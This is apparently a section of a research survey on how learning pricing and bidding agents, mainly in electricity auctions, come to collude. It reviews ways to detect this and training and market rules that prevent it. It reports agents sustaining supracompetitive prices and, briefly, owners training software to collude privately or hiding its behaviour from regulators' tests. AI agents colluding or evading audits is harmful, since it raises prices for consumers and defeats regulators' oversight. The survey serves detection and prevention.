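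A bidder may also be able to gain by deviating because its software was badly trained, and a bidder that can't gain by deviating isn't necessarily competing. For example, the two agents in the second-price processor auction could take turns winning at $0.10, even though neither could profit by deviating in any round. The tests that Seredyński and Tsaousoglou ran on their simulated grid also looked for punishment, but they required control of the agents, so an operator who has only the bids can't run them.

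### Bids that move together

Operators can also check whether rivals' bids are correlated, but correlation alone doesn't prove collusion. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, give the example of hotels in a business district that all charge more on weekdays because they all know demand is higher then. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion could forbid this. Batteries that share a forecast can likewise make similar bids without colluding.

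An investigator can try to remove the part of each bid that public information explains, then look for correlation in what remains. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 77,684 bids from 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions for the right to assemble Ethereum's blocks. It found strong correlations even between bidders with no sign of a conspiracy. To flag no more than 5 percent of these pairs, an investigator would have to set the correlation threshold somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81. The range is wide because Xu and colleagues weren't sure whether bidders that submit at almost the same moment share infrastructure or are real competitors.

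A longer investigation wouldn't solve this. When the researchers used about thirty times as many auctions for the same pairs, the correlation that chance could produce fell from 0.153 to 0.028. But the top 5 percent of pairs still had correlations above 0.893, barely down from 0.910, because these correlations were real. Some came from companies that legally bid under several names. A screen for conspiracies would first flag five pairs of names, with correlations of up to 0.992, in which both names belonged to the same company.

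Shared software can also cause correlation, though the effect may be small. In a simulated auction where agents did not communicate, Xu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.053 between agents that ran the same language model with different instructions, and almost none between agents that ran different models. Examining each bidder separately does not solve this problem, because coordination may be visible only when bids are compared.

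Xu and colleagues suggest counting independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate conspiracies from lawful shared operation. When they grouped 40 bidding names into 23 companies, the standard index of market concentration rose from 0.066 to 0.228, where 1 means a single bidder. The Australian battery market also looked far more concentrated when researchers grouped batteries by software provider. High concentration isn't evidence of misconduct, but an operator can use it to decide where to look. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) recommends closer scrutiny of shared software vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

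### Auditing a company's records

Outside an auction, a regulator usually can't recalculate the market outcome at a different price, because nobody knows how much the company would have sold. Hartline and colleagues propose estimating those sales from the company's own records. In every round, the software logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the amount sold.

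Suppose the software charges 40 cents in a tenth of rounds, chosen at random, and sells 0.6 units each time. The auditor divides the 0.6 units by the one-in-ten probability, which gives 6 units for each of those rounds, and enters zero for every other round. The average is 0.6 units per round, which is what the company would have sold by charging 40 cents every time. The auditor can repeat the calculation for the other prices to estimate roughly what each would have earned.

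The auditor then finds the best replacement for each price the company used, such as charging 60 cents whenever it had charged 66. The average gain from these replacements is the company's regret. A company that competes should have little regret, because it already charges about the best price given what its rivals do. The company passes the audit if its estimated regret plus a margin of error is below a set limit.

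A simpler test would compare the company's profit with what the best single price would have earned, but colluding companies could pass it. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller always charges 0.66. The other can recognize buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn it more, yet it could gain by charging 0.60 whenever it charges 0.66. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that agents with low regret by the simpler measure can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a market where every customer must buy from one of two firms. In their model, agents with low regret by the stricter measure end up close to the Nash price.

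The audit needs an enormous amount of data. A sufficient number of rounds is

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kp/r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p is the highest of them and π is the lowest probability that the software ever gives to a price. With this many rounds, the audit passes a company whose regret is at most r, and fails one whose regret is at least 2r, with probability 1 − α or more.

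Suppose the software chooses among five prices, none above 1, each with a probability of at least 5 percent. The regulator wants 95 percent confidence of catching a regret of 1/64, the gain from deviating in the two-supplier example. The formula gives about 2.5 billion rounds, or 24,000 years of five-minute auctions. If the software chose some price with only the minimum 5 percent probability in every round, the company could not pass with less than a quarter of that many rounds, because the margin of error alone would be too large. More random pricing would shorten the audit, but it would also increase the company's regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, acknowledge that the method requires many rounds and consider it better suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

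A grid operator can avoid most of this problem by recalculating an auction directly from the bids, rather than waiting for the software to try every alternative.

### What does passing the audit prove?

The original audit worked only if the software tried each price at least occasionally. The 2025 version drops this condition, so a company may avoid certain prices, for example by charging $2.99 but never $3.00. For a price the software never tried, the auditor assumes the highest sales the records allow. If a company sold 0.4 units at 50 cents and never tried 60 cents, the auditor assumes it would also have sold 0.4 units at 60 cents. If it never tried anything below 50 cents, the auditor assumes a lower price would have won the whole market.

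Missing evidence therefore counts against the company. A competitive company that rarely experiments could fail, but the rule also stops a colluding company from passing just because its software never tried to undercut anyone, as with the locked-in agents of Chica and colleagues.

A company that passes the audit has shown only that its prices make sense for some plausible cost. Hartline and colleagues show this with two Q-learning sellers whose costs were 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive equilibrium of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, double the example limit of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. It would therefore pass if the regulator considered a cost of 0.3 plausible. These estimates came from a million rounds, which suggests that an audit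 could be informative well before it meets the formal guarantee.

The result also applies only to the period in the records. The same software could collude the next time a company trains it.

The audit can detect both collusion with punishment and naive collusion, because in both cases the company usually passes up immediate profit. It can't tell them apart, or tell either from incompetence. Hartline and colleagues consider it reasonable for incompetent software to fail the audit, since good algorithms are readily available. Their assumption that a company's costs stay constant is harder to accept for batteries, where the value of stored energy changes throughout the day.

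### Testing the software

Investigators who can run the software can test how it reacts to situations that never arose in the market. The forced-deviation test does this, but it misses naive collusion, which involves no punishment. It can also produce false alarms, because some simulated pricing agents cut their prices after any disturbance.

Collusion can't be identified just by checking what information the software uses. The economist Joseph Harrington has suggested that, in simple simulated markets, the right rule would be to ban algorithms that respond to rivals' past prices, though he doesn't recommend this for real markets. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that the rule would fail even in a simple market. Its Q-learning agents saw only their own previous price, but over 100 simulations their prices still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash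 level.

When Courthoud forced one of these agents to undercut, its rival couldn't see the cut and kept its price. The first agent had learned to punish itself for undercutting, so it lowered its price even further, earned less for a few rounds and returned to the high price. Late in training, the agents rarely tried two unusual prices in a row, so they had little chance to discover that they could undercut and stay at the lower price.

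Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose a test for investigators who can query the software but don't know the market's costs or demand. The investigators stop the agents from learning, query how each would respond to every possible combination of recent prices, and draw an arrow from each combination to the one that would follow.

With two firms and three prices, there are nine price combinations. In the simplest competitive equilibrium, all nine lead directly to both firms charging the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, seven lead first to both firms charging the low price, which is the punishment, and only from there to both charging the high price.

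In a test on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning agents with 15 prices, the collusion index had a correlation of 0.67 with the size of the largest bottleneck and −0.67 with the number of combinations that led directly to the final prices. Both measures were uninformative for very impatient agents, which hardly ever colluded.

This test also misses naive collusion. The arrows form the same pattern whether two agents always charge the high price or always charge the low one, and the method doesn't use the prices themselves. It misses collusion sustained by permanent punishment too. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that looked competitive included a collusive price protected by the threat of low prices forever, although agents that had learned by trial and error rarely used such threats. A bottleneck can also come from an operating constraint, or from an arbitrary response to a situation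 the agent hardly ever met in training. Eschenbaum and Meylahn give no cutoff and treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to investigate further, not as a finding of collusion.

The number of queries needed grows with the number of firms and the length of the agents' memory. Two firms with 15 possible prices and a memory of one round require 225 queries per agent, while four firms with a memory of two rounds would require about 2.6 billion. Investigators would also have to verify that the software they query is the software the company uses. Hartline and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that companies can hide bad behavior from tests.

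### Examining the training process

Courthoud also tested for collusion by freezing one agent's strategy and retraining the other, letting it explore again. The retrained agent found a more profitable strategy if the two had been colluding, but not if its rival always charged the Nash price. Retraining can reveal profitable deviations that take several rounds, which a single forced price cut would miss. But he considers this test unworkable in a real market, because the company would lose money while its software experimented and all its rivals would have to freeze their strategies.

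His alternative uses experiments the software has already run. For each situation and price, the investigator takes the most recent recorded profit and the situation that followed, then uses these to calculate the best strategy. This requires data from only one company and doesn't disturb the market.

In simulations, the calculated strategy was more competitive than the original when the agents had been colluding. When the rival charged the Nash price, the calculation produced no better strategy. The results were noisy, however, and in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, the calculated strategy did not earn significantly more than the original. Old records could also be a problem, because if the software stopped exploring long ago, its last attempt to undercut may have been against a rival that was still learning and has since changed its strategy.

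Reading the source code is of limited help in detecting collusion. Hartline and colleagues note that it is expensive, could expose trade secrets and reveals little about what a neural network will do. Chica and colleagues also showed that the same Q-learning code can settle on either a high or a competitive price. An investigator would therefore need the training logs and the final Q-tables, which might show whether an agent ever tried to undercut its rivals and whether it earned less afterwards because they retaliated.

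Evidence of collusion can also come from how people configured the software. Carissimo (2025) models designers who strategically choose their algorithms' settings before the algorithms compete, and finds that this choice creates new ways to collude. Documents showing that rivals had agreed on settings would be much stronger evidence than a pattern in prices.

### An order for the tests

A grid operator could begin with the data it already has and ask for more access only if its suspicions survive.

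| Step | Main false alarm | Main miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check whether plants or lines were at their limits when prices were high | Outdated capacity data make scarcity look like withholding | A company falsely reports that a plant is unavailable |
| 2. Change one company's bid and recalculate the auction | The company has costs the operator doesn't know about, or poor software | The company overstates its costs, or rivals take turns |
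| 3. Group bidders by owner and software supplier, and compare their bids | Bidders share a forecast | Rivals coordinate without shared software or strongly correlated bids |
| 4. Force price cuts and rises in a copy of the software, and search for the best deviation | The software returns to the same price after any disturbance | The copy differs from the software in use, or the search overlooks a complex deviation |
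| 5. Examine training logs and settings | Normal experiments look like attempts to cooperate | The logs are incomplete |

The second step should count most. If no company could have gained by changing its bid, market power or scarcity is enough to explain the price, unless the bidders were taking turns. If a company could have gained in many auctions, across a realistic range of costs, that justifies asking for the bidding software. Where the operator doesn't run an auction, a regret audit could replace this step, but only if the software makes enough random choices.

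Correlated bids alone would be a poor reason to demand a company's code. 39 bidders form 741 pairs, so a screen with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 37 pairs even if nobody was colluding.

The last two steps matter most for choosing a remedy, because they can help show whether the high prices depend on punishment. If they don't, the collusion is naive, and training the agents differently could be enough.

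## Which ways of training agents prevent collusion?

Naive collusion lasts because the agents never learn that undercutting is profitable. One remedy is to let them learn this without actually undercutting.

### Learning from actions not taken

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares two versions of Q-learning in a market where two firms sell identical products that cost $2 to make. Customers buy one unit per round from the cheaper firm, or half a unit from each if the prices are equal, and pay at most $10. The agents have no memory and a discount factor of zero, so they can't be punishing each other.

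| Learning rule | Estimate for the price charged | Estimates for all other prices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × profit earned | Unchanged |
| Learning from actions not taken | 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × profit earned | 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × profit that price would have earned |

Suppose both firms charge $8, so each earns $3 a round, and an agent's estimate for $8 has settled at $3. Its estimate for $7.90 is $2.50, left over from rounds in which the rival charged less. An ordinary agent never revises that estimate, so it keeps charging $8. Under the other rule, the agent calculates that it would have sold the whole unit at $7.90 and earned $5.90. Its estimate for $7.90 rises to $2.84 after one round and $3.15 after two. That is more than its estimate for $8, so the agent undercuts its rival. Prices keep falling until neither firm could have earned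 more by charging a different price.

In 100 simulations, the ordinary agents settled on a median price of $8.34 and never went below $5.06. The agents that learned from actions they had not taken always settled on $2.13, a Nash price, and did so in about 105 rounds, compared with about 4,600 for the ordinary agents. Asker and colleagues also prove that when agents that learn this way ignore the future, any prices they settle on are a Nash equilibrium. Ordinary agents can settle on any price on the list, depending on their starting estimates.

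The method requires the agent to know what its rival charged and how customers would have responded had the agent charged a different price. In an electricity auction, an agent could work this out by recalculating the result with a different bid, but only if the operator publishes rivals' bids, as Australia's does.

A cruder version needs much less information. It uses only the rule that lowering the price never reduces sales. If the agent sold half a unit at $8, it would have sold at least half a unit at $7 and at most half a unit at $9. The agent corrects any estimate that contradicts these limits. With this change alone, final prices ranged from $2.03 to $3.84. The benefit was smaller when the products weren't identical.

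### The same agents with foresight

Learning from actions not taken is less effective at preventing collusion when agents value future profits. Asker and colleagues repeated the simulations with a discount factor of 0.95 and agents that remembered the last round's prices. They also reduced the number of prices agents could choose from 100 to 25, which raised the highest Nash price from $2.13 to about $2.51.

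| What the agent learns from | Final price, no memory or foresight | Median final price, memory and foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | $8.34 (median) | $10.00 |
| Its own price, plus the rule that lower prices never sell less | $2.03–3.84 (range) | $7.50 |
| Every price on the list | $2.13 (all runs) | $6.25 |

The agent can calculate what a lower price would have earned this round, but not how its rival would have responded in later rounds. It estimates later profits from its starting numbers and a few early experiments. If its estimates of profits after undercutting are too low, the agent avoids undercutting even when the rival would not start a price war. Adding a third firm lowered the median from $6.25 to $3.34.

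### Agents that avoid dominated actions

Nisan and Zerah prove that a much wider class of algorithms can't sustain collusion in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues studied. In their definition, an action is δ-dominated if some other action would have earned strictly more against the rivals' actual choices in all but a share δ of the rounds so far, whether or not the agent ever tried either action. For example, if a price of $60 would have earned more than a price of $66 in 990 of the first 1,000 rounds, then $66 is 0.01-dominated after those rounds.

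An algorithm is domination-avoiding if it almost stops choosing dominated actions. Formally, for every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, in the long run, the algorithm chooses δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds, whatever its rivals do.

The theorem uses iterated elimination, a standard procedure from game theory. This procedure removes every action that earns less than some other single action no matter what the rivals do, then repeats the check with the actions that remain. If every agent in a finite game is domination-avoiding, the share of rounds in which they play the removed actions tends to zero.

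The table below shows how this works with five prices. It gives a firm's profit under Nisan and Zerah's formula when production is free and every customer must buy from one of the two firms. If the firms could choose any price, the Nash price would be $2.

| Own price | Rival charges $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| $2 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
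| $3 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.64 |
| $4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| $5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.50 |

The firms would earn the most if both charged $5. But each firm earns more by charging $4 than $5, whatever the other charges, so both agents almost stop charging $5. They also almost stop charging $1, because charging $2 always earns more.

At first, $4 is harder to rule out, because it earns more than $3 when the rival charges $5. But once the rival has almost stopped charging $5, those rounds become a tiny share of the history. In nearly all the other rounds, $3 would have earned more than $4, so the agents abandon $4 too. The procedure can't remove either of the remaining prices, $2 and $3, because on this short list both firms charging $2 is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both charging $3.

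For two identical firms, the general result is that prices end up within two steps of the Nash price, where a step is the largest gap between neighboring prices on the list. In Calvano's market a step is about 0.04, so prices would end up within about 0.08 of the Nash price of 1.47, well below the fully collusive price of about 1.92.

### Which algorithms qualify?

| Algorithm | How it chooses | Domination-avoiding? |
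|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the rival's past mix of prices | Yes |
| Multiplicative weights | Favors prices that would have earned more in the past | Yes |
| Follow the perturbed leader | Adds random noise to past totals, then picks the best price | Yes, if restarted for ever longer periods |
| EXP3 | Like multiplicative weights, but sees only its own profits | Yes, if restarted for ever longer periods |
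| UCB bandit | Picks the best average so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried actions | No |
| Q-learning with foresight | Picks the highest estimate of present and future profit | No |

In the prisoner's dilemma studied by Douglas and colleagues, identical UCB agents end up choosing the high price, even though either agent would have earned more in any round by choosing the low one. EXP3 avoids this by choosing prices at random and giving more weight to profits from prices it rarely picks.

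An algorithm can have memory and still be domination-avoiding, as when an agent runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each possible combination of last round's prices. Q-learning fails to be domination-avoiding because it has foresight, which lets an agent accept less profit now to earn more later. Nisan and Zerah consider the exclusion of agents with foresight the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents will have it and may be able to collude.

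That is a serious limitation for electricity, because an agent that ran a battery without considering the future would sell its energy at any price above the cost of selling it. Designers might get around this by giving the agent an estimate of what its stored energy will be worth later, then training it to maximize immediate profit plus that value. The agent could then plan its own charging without planning around its rivals' reactions, but the estimate would have to leave out any benefit from keeping prices high.

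The theorem also gives no time limit. In simulations of Calvano's market, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader both reached the Nash price, but each run lasted a million rounds, which would take over nine years if auctions were held every five minutes.

Its usefulness also depends on the market. For the two quantity-setting suppliers in the first section, elimination leaves only quantities close to the Nash level of 1/3. With three suppliers, it removes nothing below 1/2, because every smaller quantity is the best reply to some combination of the other two suppliers' quantities. The fully collusive outcome, in which each supplies 1/6, therefore survives. Domination-avoiding agents might still compete in that market, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Even where the guarantee holds, it only brings prices down to the Nash level, so a power plant behind a full transmission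 line would keep its market power.

### Low regret is not always enough

Multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader are designed to have low external regret, which means that no single fixed price would have earned the agent much more. This property alone doesn't explain their competitive prices because, as the previous section noted, agents with low external regret can still charge high prices.

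Nisan and Zerah prove this with a construction in the same market as the five-price example. Suppose both firms charge $3 in seven rounds out of eight and $21 in the eighth. They share the customers equally, so each earns an average of

7/8 × 1.50 + 1/8 × 10.50 = 2.625.

Neither firm could earn as much by charging a fixed price. A firm that always charged just below $3 would win most of the customers in every round but earn only about 1.70 on average, because it would miss the chance to charge far more in the eighth round. A firm that always charged about $18 would earn a lot in the eighth round but sell almost nothing in the other seven, so it would average about 2.14. Each firm's external regret is therefore below zero, although both always charge well above the Nash price of $2.

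Swap regret, the stricter measure used in the audit by Hartline and colleagues, does reveal the problem, because it considers a separate replacement for each price. If a firm charged $18 whenever it now charges $21, it would earn about 17.1 in those rounds instead of 10.5, a gain of 0.83 per round when averaged over all rounds. Nisan and Zerah prove that every algorithm with vanishing swap regret is domination-avoiding.

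The example shows what low external regret allows, but it doesn't show that common algorithms are likely to behave this way. Two firms would need a way to charge $21 in the same rounds, and neither algorithm did anything like this in the simulations. Firms that could coordinate this way would still comply with a regulation that required only low external regret.

### Exploration, memory and foresight

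Simpler proposals keep the ordinary learning rule and change its settings. Constant exploration prevents naive collusion in the bandit model of Douglas and colleagues, but it reduces the owner's profit indefinitely. In their example game, with payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3, if two competing agents each choose at random in a tenth of rounds, each charges the high price by mistake in one round out of twenty and loses about 4.5 percent of its profit.

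Temporary exploration was less effective in the simulations of Asker and colleagues. Their agents without foresight experimented less and less over 10,000 rounds and then stopped. In the most extreme version, the agents still chose at random in 40 percent of rounds just before they stopped, yet the median price fell only to $4.15, nearly twice the Nash price. Giving agents the knowledge that cutting a price never reduces sales lowered prices more and required less experimentation.

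Restricting memory prevents agents from punishing one another for past prices, but high prices may not depend on punishment. When choosing from 25 prices, ordinary agents without memory or foresight charged an average of $8.33. Adding memory raised this to $8.73, and adding foresight as well raised it to $9.83. Agents with neither therefore reached about four fifths of the final markup over the highest Nash price.

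The infrastructure studies are consistent with this. When Seredyński and Tsaousoglou retrained their generators with little memory or foresight, the punishments disappeared but bids did not generally fall. In Zai and Berry's spectrum simulations, firms without memory settled on low prices that could be Nash equilibria, and firms with more memory sometimes charged more. But neither study separates the effect of punishment from the effects of market power or the difficulty of learning.

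A general memory limit would hurt an owner whose agent needs past data to predict demand, wind or congestion. A narrower limit could cover only rivals' past behavior, though prices also reveal some of that information. Reducing an agent's foresight hurts owners of batteries and of power plants that are expensive to start, since they have to plan ahead. It might do little harm to a wireless provider that resets its price every few minutes.

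Limiting agents' foresight is most useful when combined with a better learning rule. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, prices were still above $8 when ordinary agents had no foresight, and above $6 when agents learned from every price but kept their foresight. Only the two changes together reliably produced Nash prices.

### Penalizing punishment

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes a method called CURB that keeps foresight but discourages retaliation. During training, it subtracts a penalty from the agent's profit:

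training reward = profit − λ × TV.

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and TV is the total variation distance between the agent's prices after a rival's price cut and its prices at other times. TV is 0 if the agent chooses prices the same way in both situations, and 1 if the two sets of prices never overlap. In the experiments, a price counted as a cut if it was below the median of recent prices.

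The penalty alone could leave both agents charging the collusive price whatever the other did, so CURB also adds invented experiences to the training data, in which the agent undercuts its rival and the rival does not retaliate. With both, the collusion index in Calvano's market fell from 0.88 to about 0.003. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone had almost no effect. With three firms, the method needed a stronger penalty.

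The invented experiences let agents learn from actions they did not take, so CURB may also reduce naive collusion, although the paper does not establish this. CURB's mathematical guarantee covers only two firms and only collusion that depends on punishment.

An owner would have good reasons to refuse this training. The invented experiences teach its agent that rivals won't retaliate, so the owner could lose money if they do. The penalty may also discourage ordinary competition, because matching a rival's price cut looks much like punishing the rival for it.

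### Would owners choose safer training?

Owners as a group have little reason to train their agents in ways that prevent collusion. In simulations by Asker and colleagues, each firm earned about $3.17 a round at the median price of $8.34, but less than 7 cents at $2.13.

An individual owner has more reason to switch learning rules. If its rival kept charging $8.34, an agent that learned to charge slightly less could nearly double its profit until the rival responded. Asker and colleagues also doubt that real pricing software ignores what other prices would have earned, since even a simple shopkeeper thinks about this. Competition between owners could therefore spread the better learning rule without regulation. But owners would have no similar reason to give up foresight, and a more advanced algorithm can reach collusive prices faster, as Frick's neural-network agents did.

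Someone other than the agents' owners, such as a grid operator or spectrum manager, would probably have to impose the full restriction. The operator could make it a condition of submitting automated bids. Where a few suppliers provide most of the software, as with Australian batteries, the operator could deal with those suppliers instead of every owner. Abada and Lambin's proposal that a regulated body trade while the agents learn would shift some of the cost from the owners to the public.

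Checking compliance would be difficult. Domination avoidance describes an algorithm's behavior in the long run, so no finite set of market records can prove or disprove it. Hartline and colleagues list several alternatives:

- The owner submits a mathematical proof that its code meets a formal specification.
- The regulator runs the software through a standard set of tests.
- The owner attaches a monitoring program, proposed by Chassang and Ortner, that keeps the software's regret low.
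- The regulator audits the software's regret using the owner's records.

A rule about learning in the market would also be easy to avoid. Asker and colleagues expect firms to do much of the training in private simulations, because a million rounds in the market would take about a year even at 30 seconds each. An owner could train its agent to collude, switch off learning and submit the finished strategy. A regret audit would still cover that strategy, because it measures what the software did rather than how it learned. Hartline and colleagues designed their audit so that owners could adapt any low-regret algorithm to pass it, with only a small increase in regret.

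### What if only some firms comply?

The domination-avoidance theorem applies only when every agent complies. In the five-price example, suppose one firm uses a compliant agent and the other always charges $5. The compliant agent's best reply is $4, which earns it 2.92 and its rival 1.34. Both earn more than the 1.00 they would each get if both charged $2, so the rival can profitably keep prices high without punishing anyone.

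Hartline and colleagues construct a case in which one seller manipulates another into charging high prices in a substantial share of rounds, and both earn more than they would by competing. The manipulated seller uses a mean-based algorithm, a type that includes multiplicative weights and is domination-avoiding. Both sellers have low external regret, so a check based on that measure would miss the manipulation.

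Evidence from real markets is mixed. Lee notes that in the German petrol study, margins did not rise when only one of two local rivals adopted pricing software. This suggests that a single firm with a different approach can sometimes prevent collusion. However, Lee also cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when only some had faster pricing technology.

An operator would therefore need to check every large bidder, including those that set prices by hand or by a fixed rule. In the five-price example, the firm that always charges $5 could raise its profit from 1.34 to 2.19 by charging $3, so it would fail a regret audit. The compliant firm would pass, even though it charges twice the Nash price.

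## Which market rules prevent collusion?

A market operator decides what data to publish, which bids to accept and how to set the price, but it usually has no say in how companies train their software. Researchers have tested only some of these market rules on learning agents.

| Rule | Evidence from learning agents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish less data | Simulations, with mixed results | Australian bids before and after a reform |
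| Cap prices or bids | One simulated UK market, on market power | Theory |
| Trade against the agents | Simulated electricity markets, little benefit | – |
| Tax or penalize collusive outcomes | Simulated electricity markets, some benefit | – |
| Let the platform learn its own rules | A simulated online shop | – |
| Limit software suppliers' shares | None known | Australian battery bids |
| Increase the number of owners | Simulated batteries | Theory, with Californian and Texan data |
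| Build more line capacity | One simulated grid | Theory |
| Make demand more responsive | None known | Theory |
| Encourage forward contracts | None known | Theory |
| Pay each seller its own bid | None known for generators | Theory and an experiment, which disagree |

### Publishing less, later or only in total

A battery owner deciding at 5 p.m. whether to sell needs to know how much energy other batteries still hold. If they are nearly empty, power will be scarce at 7 p.m. and waiting makes sense. If they are full, the owner should probably sell now. But the owner can also tell from this total whether rivals could undercut it later, and from data on individual batteries which rivals sold more than usual.

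In March 2024, Australia's rule-maker, AEMC, decided that the market operator, AEMO, should publish the total charge of each region's batteries in near real time and the charge of each battery the next day (AEMC, 2024). AGL, an energy company, had opposed this because of the commercial risks. But in research four months later, AEMC staff advised against publishing anything that might reveal "a competitor's ability to store or generate electricity". *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), the study of Australian battery bids, found that the reform improved scheduling but also brought the bids of batteries with the same software closer together, relative to other batteries.

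Regional totals can reveal the charge of individual batteries if a region has few of them. With two owners, each can subtract its own charge from the total to learn the other's exactly. A software supplier with many customers in a region could also subtract the charge of all their batteries if it pooled their data. AEMO scheduled the regional totals for July 2027 because it expected that there would be enough batteries by then to conceal individual positions. Eschenbaum dates the totals to July 2025, when AEMO's Enhancing Reserve Information (ERI) project started publishing data on individual batteries. If the later date is right, the changes he measured followed the release of day-old data alone.

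Delay gives a supplier more time to profit before its rivals find out. If the two suppliers in the first section needed L rounds to discover a deviation, collusion would hold only if

δ^L ≥ 9/17.

A one-day delay covers 288 five-minute rounds, so δ would have to be at least 0.998 per round to sustain collusion. The generators on the simulated seven-location grid had a discount factor of 0.99, which would be too low for any delay longer than about five hours. The one-day threshold corresponds to an interest rate of 89 percent per day, and a real owner is far more patient than that. Delay would do more to stop software with a short horizon than to stop its owner. The price also becomes public within minutes, so rivals may notice a deviation immediately even if they can't tell who deviated.

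A third option is to withhold some data altogether. AEMO publishes data on every network constraint every five minutes, and AEMC staff report that some companies use this data to work out roughly how much each rival will produce for the rest of the day. Among other changes, the staff suggest publishing only the constraints that are currently binding or violated.

Withholding individual bids would do more damage. Agents could no longer calculate what a different bid would have earned, and that calculation was the most effective protection against naive collusion in the simulations by Asker and colleagues. Outside researchers also needed published bids to test the Australian batteries. Secrecy wouldn't prevent all collusion anyway, because bandit algorithms can collude without seeing their rivals' choices. A sensible compromise would be to publish totals promptly where there are many owners,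 and individual bids after a delay of weeks. Owners mainly need the totals for scheduling, and researchers can wait for the bids.

### Caps on prices and bids

A price cap limits how much colluding suppliers can charge. It can also make collusion easier to sustain, although AEMC staff argue that it makes collusion harder to sustain because there is less to gain. If an operator caps the price at 0.4 in the two-supplier example, the most profitable arrangement is for each to supply 0.3 and earn 0.12. A supplier that deviates gains only 0.0025 for one round and loses about 0.009 in every later round. This milder collusion therefore holds at discount factors of 0.22 or more, whereas full collusion, which the cap rules out, requires at least 0.53 without the cap.

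A price cap can also give rivals a price to aim for. AEMC staff cite a study by Knittel and Stango in which US credit card companies tended to move their prices towards legal ceilings that were above the competitive level.

Market-wide price caps in electricity are often too high to affect prices on an ordinary evening. In March 2023, an Australian battery moved its offers from the price floor to $10,000 and $15,000 per megawatt-hour and set the market price, according to the Australian regulator, as cited in *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (Anunrojwong, Balseiro and colleagues, 2024). A cap that allows such bids can't prevent a price increase of a few dollars. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (2020) used a learning bidder in a simulated UK market to look for a better cap and a limit on the share of capacity any one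 owner can hold, but it studied market power rather than collusion.

An operator could instead cap each plant's bid near its cost, which for a battery includes opportunity cost. If the cap is too low, the battery may sell at 5 p.m. and be empty at 7 p.m., when customers need it more. California applies such caps to batteries, but its market monitor found they had very little effect on what the batteries did. The monitor recommended caps that vary by hour to reflect the value of waiting to sell.

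### A rule that makes batteries withhold more

Anunrojwong and colleagues show that a rule against one kind of strategic behavior can make another worse. US markets trade electricity first a day ahead, based on forecast demand, and again in real time, when only fast generators can adjust. A battery owner with market power sells too little overall and moves some of its sales from the day-ahead market to real time. Because this shift is easy to see in market data, a regulator might require each battery's expected real-time sales to be zero, while still letting it respond to surprises. This rule limits when batteries sell but not what they bid, and it can lead the owner to sell even less overall.

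Suppose forecast demand is 65 megawatt-hours in one hour and 135 in another, and half the generators are fast. A cost-minimizing operator would charge a lossless battery with 35 megawatt-hours in the low-demand hour and discharge it in the high-demand hour, so the generators would produce 100 in each. The table shows the results of the paper's formulas, assuming the forecast is correct.

| Who runs the battery | Sold day ahead | Sold in real time | Total | Share of possible cost savings |
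|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 35 | 0 | 35 | 100% |
| Private owner | 15 | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| Private owner under the rule | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 75% |

Without the rule, the owner has already locked in a price for 15 megawatt-hours when the real-time market opens. Selling 5 more lowers only the real-time price, so the owner is willing to sell them. Under the rule, the owner moves only half of those 5 megawatt-hours to the day-ahead market and withholds the rest. Anunrojwong and colleagues prove that the rule always increases withholding, lowers battery profits and raises generation costs, no matter how many batteries compete.

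They also examine a subsidy for selling more. It can reduce generation costs, but never by more than the regulator spends on it.

The battery owners in this model act strategically but don't learn. Each owner knows how demand and prices behave and chooses its best policy in a Nash equilibrium, without rewarding or punishing rivals. The results therefore concern market power rather than collusion, and learning agents might respond to the rule differently.

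### Can an operator train the market to compete?

An operator could also enter the market itself. Abada and Lambin tried this with an agent that maximized total welfare, but it did not significantly reduce collusion among learning batteries. In a Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, Zhang (2023) tested the idea in Abada and Lambin's model and in a simpler electricity market with Q-learning agents. Neither the welfare-maximizing agent nor limits on battery and output capacity brought the desired improvement, but taxes and a reward-punishment scheme imposed on the agents could improve welfare in both models. For each measure, Zhang calculated the equilibrium, then checked whether learning agents would reach the predicted improvement.

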